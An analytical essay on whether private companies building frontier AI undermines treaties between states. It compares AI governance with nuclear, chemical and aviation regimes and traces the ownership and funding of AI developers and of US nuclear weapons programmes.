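# Private companies as the builders of frontier AI, and what this means for treaties between states

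## What is the objection that companies, not states, build frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all the organisations that train these models, known as frontier developers, are companies. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the models to sell access to them. Writers on AI policy often compare AI to nuclear weapons, but nuclear weapons came out of government programmes. Many of these writers conclude from this difference that agreements between governments, whatever they achieved for nuclear weapons, will not work for AI, because governments would be making promises about something that others build. This is the private-leadership objection. Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* lists it among the popular arguments against comparing the two technologies.

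### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds only states that consent to it. Usually a government signs first and ratifies later, often after a vote in its legislature. Once the treaty is in force for a country, that country is a state party and has a duty to the other parties to comply with it. Companies do not ratify treaties, and treaties rarely impose duties on them directly.

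Firms come under the rules one level down, through national implementation: the domestic laws and agencies by which a state makes its people and companies follow the treaty. Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody may train a model above a certain size without passing a safety test. No developer in California would owe China anything. Congress would have to write the test into American law and give some agency the power to license, inspect and fine, and the developer would then have to obey that agency. If Congress did nothing and an untested model appeared, China's complaint would lie against the United States, which under the general law of treaties could not plead its own domestic law as an excuse. (Whether the developer's conduct would also count as an act of the American state is a separate matter, for the rules of attribution.)

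### The agencies that AI proposals borrow from

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology, according to Afina and Lewis (2023) in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. It also runs safeguards, which use accounting and inspections to check that civil nuclear material is not used in weapons.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, a ban in force since 1997. Its inspectors verify the destruction of declared stockpiles and visit commercial chemical plants.

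The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency created by the Chicago Convention of 1944. It adopts common technical standards, which states apply to their airlines, aircraft and airports.

Each of these bodies combines a technical staff with a treaty that nearly every state has joined, and this combination attracts people who want binding rules for AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has done much the same, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Law and Ho look for lessons in the IAEA's double mission to promote a technology and to control it, which is roughly what most governments want for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of the academic literature, found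 nuclear models most prominent in proposals about safety standards, compliance monitoring and verification. Other precedents in use include ICAO and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The IAEA and the OPCW have a mixed record. A Lawfare article describes the trouble they had over Iran, Syria and Russia, and warns that any "IAEA for AI" must allow for similar trouble. But the difficulties in those cases came from governments, not from private ownership.

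### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the objection runs like this:

1. Companies build frontier AI.
2. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it.
3. States cannot, or will not, control what the companies build.
4. So a treaty between states cannot control frontier AI.

The point about treaties is roughly correct as a matter of law, and the point about companies is nearly correct as a matter of fact. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts 51 notable machine-learning models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. But these points don't establish the argument's conclusion, because national implementation exists for cases where a state has made a promise about the conduct of others. Private firms already make chemicals and fly airliners under treaties. The argument depends on the claim that states cannot or will not control what the companies build.

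That claim combines four separate claims. A person can accept any one of them and reject the others, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

| Obstacle | What the claim amounts to | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reach | No willing state has jurisdiction over the firm or its operations | Where firms, staff and data centres are; what domestic statutes allow |
| Power to enforce | The state has jurisdiction, but the firm can evade or outlast it | Orders obeyed or ignored, fines paid, controls circumvented |
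| Information | The state could punish a breach but cannot tell whether one has happened | What officials may inspect and test, and whether they understand the results |
| Will | The state could do all of this and prefers not to | Laws passed, dropped or left unenforced when the state's own firms bear the cost |

### Who presses which version

Hardly anyone defends the claim about legal reach outright. The closest concern is that companies will look for more permissive countries, which Simon Chesterman, a professor of law in Singapore, calls regulatory arbitrage in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). But the paper also describes the chokepoints of frontier AI (computing power, cloud services, and the development and deployment of models) as concentrated in a few firms in a few jurisdictions. That is bad news for anyone worried about private power, but it helps a treaty, since only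 a few governments would need to have the right laws.

Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero argue that even harsh restrictions could not be fully enforced, because governments hold no monopoly on the chips, the talent or the know-how. They cite the chipmaker Nvidia's repeated circumvention of American export controls. This example is at least relevant, since it concerns a firm working around a rule in force. The point about monopoly seems weaker to the extent that a regulator needs leverage over a firm, not sole possession of what the firm uses. Klyman and Piliero themselves say that more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the relevant computing power is American or Chinese, and they think this lets the two powers decide what controls to place on advanced systems.

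Much of their case also has nothing to do with companies. Once somebody releases a model openly, anyone can copy it and strip out its guardrails at little cost, whether it came from a company or a government laboratory. Their recommendations are also largely for states, which they say should agree on norms of behaviour, require companies to assess risks before deployment, and hold each country responsible for its commercial entities, as the Outer Space Treaty does. They reject locking down AI development on the nuclear pattern, which is narrower than rejecting treaties.

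Chesterman (2025) writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that when governments have used antitrust and intellectual property law against technology companies, the companies' lawyers have left the state's "hopelessly outgunned". But he also notes that China broke up technology companies between 2020 and 2023, including Alibaba into six entities, while the sector lost trillions of dollars in share value. He comments that Beijing was willing to bear costs at which Washington or Brussels might balk. If so, Washington and Brussels are held back at least partly by a lack of willingness, and the Chinese example is evidence about that rather than about legal capacity.

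*The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the information problem. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman was running the AI developer Inflection AI when the essay appeared. They argue that, outside China, a handful of companies control what AI models can do, who can use them and where they run. Because these companies guard their computing power and algorithms, they alone understand most of what they are creating. Bremmer and Suleyman expect this gap in understanding between companies and governments to grow, because AI develops faster than governments regulate. They conclude that an agreement among states alone would leave out the actors who matter. They want companies to attend the summits and sign the agreements, but without the standing of states, which should keep a final veto.

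This position is in tension with itself, because a government veto is worth something only if governments have enough control over AI to implement a treaty. The essay's own evidence suggests that they do. Bremmer and Suleyman grant that governments have regulated digital platforms when they had the political will, as the European Union did with its data protection law, even if it took a decade or more. To remedy officials' ignorance of AI, they propose an audit system with direct access to the core technology, and only a state can compel a company that refuses access.

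Some first-hand testimony supports their claim that governments are ignorant. Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* draws on Joanna Bryson's time as an expert for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that began with the G7. At least a few of the experts there believed that corporations did not take governments seriously, and that governments had set up the partnership to become competent at negotiating with them. This is a few insiders' impression from the partnership's first years, and governments have built more capacity since. Chesterman notes the safety institutes that followed the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and a 2026 Trump administration scheme for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. The American scheme is voluntary, so for now officials learn what the developers agree to show them.

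There is plenty of evidence about states' will to act, and most of it is discouraging. Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation researcher, wrote in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, June 2023) that states take collective action only once they agree that a threat is credible and agree on what it is. He found no such agreement about AI. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, he also lists the dominance of private enterprises and the intangibility of software among the differences between AI and nuclear technology. But his advice, to identify specific pathways to catastrophe before devising controls, addresses the lack of consensus and would be equally good if government ministries built the models.

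Chesterman repeatedly returns to political will. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an earlier essay in Just Security, separates three factors: the shift of power into private hands, states' fear of driving innovation elsewhere, and the dysfunction of global processes. That dysfunction would hamper a treaty even between states that owned every model. The 2026 essay adds the example of the export controls that the Biden administration put on the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025 (the weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model). The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the controls on advanced chips. The government had changed, while American law and chip supply were much the same as before.

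Chesterman also cites the wording of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. States commit themselves to various actions by 2030 but only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights. This difference shows less than it might appear to, because the Compact is soft law, an agreed text without legal force. It does not bind the states either, and stronger wording would not have bound the companies.

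Private ownership may do the most damage to governments' political will, because companies can influence it. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023) treats the private sector's influence on policy and the changing relation between government and industry as separate challenges. The distinction is useful because a firm that cannot defy its government may still persuade it not to pass the law implementing a treaty.

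Still, a state's refusal to regulate alone is poor evidence that it would refuse to regulate with others. The fear Chesterman reports is of losing out to countries without rules. A treaty that put the same rules on those countries would remove some of the reason for that fear, if each side believed the other would comply.

### Hatz's reply to the critics

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, gives the critics a different answer. She searched academic databases and the web for works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and kept 43. She also lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, it develops quickly and unpredictably, people disagree about its risks, and non-state actors lead its development. She accepts these differences, but her main finding is that authors use the comparison for several purposes that do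 not depend on close similarity.

The nuclear comparison still offers useful vocabulary, such as the theory of deterrence, which helps to describe rivalry between states even where the weapons differ. It also offers a warning. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed, on one reading in the review, because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and an AI treaty that froze one country's lead would invite the same response. Nuclear history also shows that governments have seriously discussed schemes that would ordinarily look naive. On this view, finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson from the comparison.

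Hatz's reply is fair, but limited. She included only works that engage with a nuclear case to make recommendations for AI, and people who write such works have mostly decided beforehand that the case is worth learning from. More importantly, her reply defends the nuclear analogy without strengthening the case for a treaty. A reader could accept all of it and still believe that no government will restrain its own developers. Testing that belief requires looking at treaties that were designed to govern private industry.

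### Owner, funder, customer, regulator

When people say that states "had" nuclear technology and do not "have" AI, they conflate several ways a state can be involved with a technology. A state can own the laboratory and its products, fund work that others carry out and keep, buy the technology as a customer, or regulate what others may build, sell or export.

States move between these positions and often hold more than one. The American government kept nuclear technology almost exclusively for military use in the 1940s, then opened the field to commercial and private users in the 1950s for fear of falling behind (RSIS, 2023). The IAEA was founded after that. Backovsky and Bryson point out that it can audit private installations as well as public ones. Each state still regulates the safety of its own nuclear facilities, according to the notes in *AI relevant regulation IAEA*, and the agency's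 safety standards are recommendations that many states adopt.

The United States government is a modest funder of frontier AI. Chesterman notes that it allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and that Google spent the same amount on DeepMind alone. The government is also a customer and, through its chip controls, a regulator. Early in 2026 the Defense Department quarrelled in public with Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked it not to use the company's Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. China has drawn its technology companies further into the state, as Bremmer and Suleyman observe, but when it broke up Alibaba it was regulating a company it did not own.

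To implement a treaty nationally, a state needs a regulator, but it does not need to own the models. Ownership might make the regulator's job easier, or harder if the state has to police its own laboratory. The objection starts from the fact that governments own almost no frontier models, but this does not settle whether they can license, inspect and if necessary stop the companies that own them.

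## How did frontier AI come to be built by companies?

From the 1960s to the 1990s the United States government paid for most American AI research but rarely carried it out itself. Universities did most of the work, and several of the leading ones, including MIT and Stanford, were private. When companies replaced the government as the main source of money and moved the most expensive research into their own laboratories, they were therefore not taking over a state programme like the one that built the atomic bomb.

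### Military money in university laboratories

AI began with private money. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American support for computing, starts its account of AI with two papers on chess-playing machines that Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories wrote in 1950. In 1956 the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth meant to set the field's research agenda, and firms such as IBM paid for their staff to attend. IBM's enthusiasm soon faded, and an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI.

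By then the armed forces were paying for AI research. The Air Force had funded almost all the work on Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, later renamed DARPA, opened an office for information processing. The agency supplied most of the American support for AI through the 1990s. It concentrated the money on a few centres, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon) and Stanford, and for about the first ten years it left researchers fairly free to choose their problems.

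AI research was typical in relying on government funding. Military agencies supplied about 80 percent of federal research and development funding in the 1950s, according to Communications of the ACM. The National Research Council found that federal money made up the vast majority of university research funds in computing.

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to funding research with a direct military use. Speech recognition shows how the results of Pentagon-funded research reached companies. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to a system that could understand continuous speech. A Carnegie Mellon program called HARPY came closest to the targets, but people disagreed about whether the tests had been fair, and the agency ended the project. IBM kept working on speech recognition. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech at Carnegie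 Mellon as students, founded Dragon Systems in 1982, won further DARPA contracts, and released a dictation program for general use in 1997. Public money had supported the research for much of the quarter-century before there was a mass-market product.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The United States came closest to a state programme for advanced AI in the 1980s. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993 in the hope of achieving machine intelligence. DARPA commissioned the book but then stopped funding it. Roland and Shiman never got full access to the agency's records, so they relied heavily on interviews and on papers that former staff had kept at home.

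The plan was structured as a pyramid, in which better chip manufacturing would support better microelectronics, and these would support new kinds of computer that could run AI software able to see, hear, speak and reason. DARPA's managers tried to advance all the layers together. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, linked the plan to the Reagan defence build-up and to worries in Congress about competition from Japan.

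Strategic Computing's layers were never integrated, and the programme produced some useful technology but no intelligent machines. Its managers dropped the weak parts and continued the rest under the name of high-performance computing. This failure is poor evidence that governments cannot build AI, because nobody else had built an intelligent machine by 1993 either. Outside researchers did the work, rather than a state laboratory, and Cooper wanted industry to take the results to market. So even the most ambitious American government effort in AI was meant from the start to hand the technology to companies.

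### Why companies took the lead after 2012

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network they trained on two graphics cards made for video games. A neural network learns from examples instead of following rules written by programmers, and it tends to perform better with more data and computation. Google hired the three the next year, and in 2014 it bought the London laboratory DeepMind.

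In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who measured the rise of industry in AI for *Science* in 2023, discuss this example in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*. The transformer was basic research, but it went almost immediately into commercial models. The older division of labour, in which universities made discoveries and companies sold them, no longer applied.

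The usual explanation for the companies' lead is the cost of computing power. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reported that industry ran almost all of the most compute-intensive training runs, at costs that academic laboratories could not sustain alone. In Canada, academic demand for graphics processors on the national research platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only a fifth of it. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015, faced the same difficulty and set up a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money for computing and staff. Microsoft then invested $1 billion.

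But cost is a better explanation for why universities fell behind than for why governments were absent. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, list the largest AI supercomputer they know of at successive dates. It was an American government machine in 2019 and 2020, a Chinese one in 2021, and Frontier, at the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge laboratory, in 2022 and 2023. In June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the largest machine on the list still belonged to the American government. Oak Ridge's computers served many scientific fields, and Frontier might have been awkward for training a language model. But a government that could pay roughly $600 million for Frontier's hardware could have paid for something more suitable.

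Companies, unlike governments, had a product to sell. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle that began when OpenAI's GPT-3 and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot showed that large models had commercial uses. Companies used investors' money to buy more chips and build better models, which attracted more users and more investors. A public laboratory has no sales revenue, so it must ask the legislature to fund each new machine. Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, against 1.9-fold for public ones, a difference that compounds to a factor of about eight over six years.

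The same revenue pays salaries that universities cannot match. It also lets a company put a whole team on one model for a year or more, which is hard to do with doctoral students who each need their own thesis.

The argument from data seems weaker, at least for language models. The Brookings article cites WhatsApp, whose users sent about 100 billion messages a day in 2020. But WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner cannot read them. Developers also trained the early large language models mostly on text from the public web, which universities could collect too. Records of how people use a chatbot may give companies more of an advantage now, but a company gets those records only once people are using its chatbot.

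### Measures of the shift

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson used data from the Computing Research Association, which tracks North American computer science departments. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to nearly 70 percent in 2020, while in the life sciences the share was between 30 and 40 percent. Companies' hiring of AI professors from American departments had also grown eightfold since 2006. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they leave out China. They also track where people work, not what they work on, so a PhD who improves a retailer's recommendations counts the same as one who trains frontier models.

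The three researchers compared the sizes of models built for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. In 2021 the average industry model was 29 times as large as the average academic one. Across all of AI, companies built 96 percent of the largest models that year, up from 11 percent in 2010. Size was a fair stand-in for computing power at the time, but the leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their models.

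The publication figures are much less lopsided. At ten leading conferences, 38 percent of papers in 2020 had a co-author from industry, compared with 22 percent in 2000. This measure overstates the companies' role by counting every paper with even one industry co-author, and understates it by missing research that companies don't publish. Even so, companies seem to have dominated the building of large models well before they dominated AI research as a whole, if they ever did.

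Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or about 92 percent, according to the newest count, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Companies and universities together produced another five, and academia alone produced one. The data are from Epoch AI, a research group that selects models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. Every model on it counts once, so a flagship system that was very expensive to train counts the same as a small, heavily cited one, and many of the 95 were far from the frontier. The chart also has no category for governments. A model from a state laboratory would presumably fall under "other", which holds two models for 2025, and a secret one would not appear at all.

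Pilz and colleagues collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers and added up the theoretical peak performance of their chips. Companies owned less than 40 percent of the total in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell from about 60 percent to about 15. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and its coverage is uneven. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues think that governments are more open about their machines than companies are, in which case the true private share is higher. Their view of government openness sounds right for science laboratories, but less so for intelligence agencies. Ownership also differs from use, since a government can rent a company's machines through the cloud.

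### Spending compared

The $1.5 billion in federal money for 2021 that Chesterman cites covered non-defence agencies' AI spending in general, not only academic research. A federal task force later proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a shared computing facility for researchers.

Companies plan to spend far more. For 2025 Microsoft announced $80 billion in AI infrastructure spending, and Amazon's cloud business announced more than $100 billion. For 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned capital spending of about $725 billion, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Even if the federal figure for 2021 had grown tenfold since then, it would be only about a fiftieth of that total. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices. The four companies planned to spend about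 twenty times that amount in a single year.

That last comparison exaggerates the scale of frontier AI, because capital spending covers more than frontier training. It pays for land, buildings, power equipment and networks as well as chips, and in Amazon's case for warehouses too. The chips last for years, and for much of that time companies use them to answer users' questions, rank advertisements or serve cloud customers. Some of those customers are frontier developers, which rent much of their computing power and so do not record it as their own capital spending. Capital spending also mostly excludes researchers' salaries, a large part of the cost of developing a model.

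The cost of a single machine is a better comparison. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer known in March 2025. Its hardware was worth an estimated $7 billion, about a fifth of the cost of the Manhattan Project. A rich state could afford several such machines, and the American defence budget is still larger than the four companies' combined capital spending. Governments own few frontier models mainly because they have not tried to build them.

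### How private are the private developers?

These measures capture little of the state's influence. Pilz and colleagues class a supercomputer as private if a company owns it and as public if a government body or university does. They class it as mixed if ownership is joint, or if the project is private but got more than a quarter of its funding from a government. Under these definitions, a company wholly owned by a state could count as private. The term "industry" in the AI Index is ambiguous in the same way.

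The leading AI developers in the United States are still largely private. Founders, employees, investors and other companies own them, and most of their revenue comes from businesses and consumers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is small compared with their commercial sales. The US government took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel that year, and some writers want it to take over frontier developers, but it has not done so. Foreign governments have invested in the developers more readily. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. Both bought minority stakes, which give them a share of any profits but probably little say over how the companies train models.

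China produced 30 of the notable models of 2025, and most of its best-known developers are ordinary private companies. Alibaba, which came third in the world with 11 models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong and funds its AI work from online retail and cloud computing. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, controlled and financed DeepSeek when its R1 model made it famous in January 2025. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, raised its money from venture investors and larger technology companies, including Alibaba.

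Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is closer to the state. It grew out of Tsinghua, a public university, and funds owned by several city governments invested in it before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Tsinghua contributed to four of the notable models of 2025. The AI Index credits only one model that year to academia alone, so most of those four must have been joint work with companies.

The Chinese state and the Communist Party also have ways to influence companies in which they own little or nothing. Chinese company law requires firms to let the Party set up an organisation inside them and to provide for its activities, and most large technology companies have a Party committee. The committee has a formal role in major decisions at state-owned enterprises, but at private companies it usually has no vote on the board, and outsiders can seldom tell how much influence it has.

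A second channel is the special management share, or golden share. A state fund buys about 1 percent of a subsidiary and receives a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. State-backed funds took such stakes in a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and in an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Both stakes were in businesses that publish news, video or other content, so they are better evidence that Beijing wants to control what people see than that it directs the training of models. Beijing's influence over AI developers probably comes less from these shares than from its general power over any company in China.

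State ownership is most obvious in the Gulf. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is a research body of the Abu Dhabi government. G42, also in Abu Dhabi, is legally a company, but its chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and its investors include Microsoft and the state fund Mubadala. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in 2025, with the crown prince as its chairman.

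These developers come closest to the nuclear pattern of state ownership, but so far they have not trained models that match the leading American or Chinese ones. They also depend on American chips, which require export licences from Washington. The United States therefore has power over them too, and may have more than the states that own them.

The table shows the situation in 2025 and early 2026. Shareholdings change with each round of investment, and several of these companies disclose little about their customers.

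| Developer | Owner | Main funder | Main customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors and staff, under the control of a non-profit foundation | Microsoft, SoftBank and other investors | Consumers and businesses |
| Anthropic | Founders, staff and investors | Investors, including Amazon and Google | Businesses, especially for programming |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet's advertising revenue | Google's users and cloud clients |
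| Alibaba | Public shareholders | Its own retail and cloud revenue | Cloud clients |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng and associates | The hedge fund High-Flyer | Software developers and users of a free chatbot |
| Moonshot | Founders and investors | Venture investors and technology companies | Chatbot subscribers and software developers |
| Z.ai | Founders, investors, city government funds and public shareholders | Venture and state funds | Chinese businesses and public bodies |
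| Technology Innovation Institute | Government of Abu Dhabi | Government of Abu Dhabi | Few paying customers, as it releases most models openly |
| Humain | Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Saudi public bodies and companies |

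## Were nuclear weapons programmes really run by states?

Governments ran nuclear weapons programmes, but in the United States companies and universities did most of the work. When the Manhattan Project began in 1942, the federal government employed neither the physicists to design an atomic bomb nor the engineers to manufacture one, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025). The Army therefore managed the project and hired others to do the work. The University of California ran Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Kodak, ran the two largest plants for enriching uranium. DuPont, a maker of explosives and chemicals, built and ran the reactors at Hanford in Washington State that produced plutonium.

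### DuPont at Hanford

In the autumn of 1942, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked a reluctant DuPont to produce plutonium. The company sent some of its best engineers to Chicago for a week to review the research. They thought regular production might be possible in 1945 if everything went well, but considered the odds poor. Groves told DuPont's executives that the outcome of the war might depend on them. Even so, it took a call from President Roosevelt to convince the company's president, according to the Nuclear Museum.

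Under its unusual contract, DuPont received a fee of one dollar, while the government paid all its costs, covered it against losses and kept any patents. The Department of Energy's official history, *DuPont Company*, explains that critics had called the firm a merchant of death after the First World War, and that its managers feared new accusations of profiteering. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 public account of the project, reports that DuPont also had to return any overhead allowance it did not spend. Other contractors did take a profit. Tennessee Eastman, for example, charged $22,500 a month, plus a sum for each production unit it ran.

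DuPont also insisted from the start on complete control of the work. The project's policy committee decided how much plutonium to make, but the company made the final decision on the type of reactor. DuPont at first accepted the Chicago scientists' plan to cool the reactors with helium, then chose water after studying the risks of leaks and the shortage of large blowers.

The government could not make DuPont stay, either. In September 1945 the company asked Groves to find a replacement and turned down a plea from the Secretary of War. General Electric took over in 1946. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which had inherited the programme from the Army, wanted DuPont to build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. DuPont demanded full responsibility for the plant and a letter from President Truman confirming its importance. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the company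 took another one-dollar fee. DuPont ran Savannah River until 1989.

DuPont had bargaining power with the American government, at least before it signed its contract. But when it left Hanford, the reactors and the plutonium stayed, and the government carried on with another firm.

### How the contractor model works

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissile material in the country (the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction). The commission also came to own nearly every plant that could produce this material. But Congress let it hire companies to run the plants, to reconcile what a Senate committee called a "Government monopoly" with free enterprise. The Department of Energy still uses this government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangement.

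Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, is a current example. The government owns the site, the equipment and the weapon designs, but a subsidiary of the engineering company Honeywell has run the laboratory under contract since 2017.

The US government's ownership of nuclear weapon designs goes back to the Second World War. A presidential directive ordered the Manhattan Project to use patents as a means of control, according to *General Patents*, a volume of the project's official history. The project then added a clause to every new contract that gave the government the rights to inventions, and renegotiated the old contracts. Since 1980, universities and small firms have been able to keep the rights to many inventions they make with federal money, but the Department of Energy can still take ownership of inventions from its weapons work.

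Sandia National Laboratories had 16,320 employees at the end of September 2025. They work for the contractor that runs the laboratories, not for the government. The Department of Energy generally requires an operator to set up a separate company for each site, and most of the workforce stays when the contractor changes. Across all the department's sites, contractors employ about 100,000 people, while the department itself employs about 14,000.

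Sandia received about $5.77 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of it from federal agencies. The government reimburses the costs of the contractor, a Honeywell subsidiary, and pays it a fee that is part fixed and part dependent on performance. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Energy Department responsible for warheads, grades the contractor each year against six goals. For 2025 it awarded the contractor 92 percent of the available award fee, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025). The performance fee available under four of the six goals came to about $8 million, or roughly 0.14 percent of the laboratory's funding. Honeywell makes little profit relative to the size of the operation, but it also puts in little capital and takes little risk, since the government covers most of the liability for a nuclear accident.

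Government ownership has not always brought good supervision. In 1989 FBI agents searched for evidence of environmental crimes at Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant owned by the Department of Energy that made plutonium parts for warheads. Rockwell, the company that ran the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. Federal auditors have criticised the department since the late 1980s for failing to hold its contractors to account.

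Contractors can also lobby the government that owns their workplace. In 2015 Lockheed Martin, which then ran Sandia, paid about $4.8 million to settle allegations that its subsidiary had used federal money to lobby for a contract extension without competition. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years* reports that Honeywell has since won such an extension, which could last until April 2037 and be worth up to about $63.55 billion. There may be good reasons not to change a warhead laboratory's operator in the middle of several weapons programmes. Still, two of the four obstacles, a government's lack of information and a company's influence over the government's will, can arise even at a site the government owns entirely.

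### Private reactors after 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on reactors by allowing companies to own and operate them with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission still owned the fuel and leased it to utilities until 1964, when Congress allowed private ownership of fuel too. Dresden, which opened near Chicago in 1960, was the first large privately financed nuclear power station in the United States.

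Reactor builders and utilities also wanted protection against the cost of an accident, because private insurers would cover only about $60 million for each plant. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which committed another $500 million of government money and capped total liability at the sum of the two. The Act covered the commission's contractors as well as private licence-holders. Utilities have since replaced the government's share for commercial reactors with a pool of their own money, but the government still indemnifies its weapons contractors. In 2024 Congress extended the law to 2065.

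In 1957, a company that wanted to run a reactor needed a licence, fuel and an indemnity from the government. Regulators therefore had leverage over the nuclear industry before it had built anything. Frontier AI developers grew large without needing any comparable permission, so a government that wanted the same leverage over them would have to legislate for it. Their size makes that politically harder, but it is not a legal barrier.

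### The Soviet Union and Britain

The Soviet programme was much more clearly a state project. The Soviet Union had no private industry to hire. A directorate under Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of the secret police, ran the work from 1945, and in 1953 it became part of the new Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name concealed its purpose. The ministry owned the mines, reactors, laboratories and closed cities, and their workers were state employees or, on many of the early building sites, prisoners.

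Britain has used both government and private managers for its nuclear weapons programme. Civil servants built the first British bomb, and government bodies ran the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston until 1993. The Ministry of Defence then hired contractors to manage what is now called the Atomic Weapons Establishment. The last was a consortium of Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs. In 2021 the ministry took the operating company back into government ownership to simplify its relationship with the establishment. The government owned the sites and was the only customer for warheads throughout, and Britain's treaty obligations on nuclear weapons did not depend on who managed the establishment.

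### What made these programmes state-run

People call the American nuclear weapons programme a state one, even though a private company employed the staff at Sandia, one of its laboratories. Four features explain the label better than the employer does: the government owned the plant and its products, was the only buyer, controlled the secrets, and set the goal. The table compares Sandia with a frontier AI developer and with a privately owned nuclear power station in the United States, a case that the usual contrast between nuclear technology and AI leaves out.

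| Feature | Sandia | Private nuclear power station | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Government owns the site, equipment and weapon designs | Company owns the plant and may own the fuel | Company owns its models, and owns or rents the computers |
| Buyer | Federal agencies | Electricity customers | Mostly businesses and consumers |
| Secrets | Government classifies information and clears staff | Company keeps trade secrets, but regulators can see them | Company decides most of what outsiders learn |
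| Goal | Government sets it | Company sets it, within a licence | Company sets it |

Government ownership mattered most when a contractor left or misbehaved. The American government could replace DuPont with General Electric because it owned what DuPont had built. If OpenAI or Anthropic refused to work with the government, officials could fine the company or perhaps restrict its sales, but they could not give its models to a rival without a new law or an emergency power that the courts would accept. However, regulators seldom need to replace a company to stop it from doing something.

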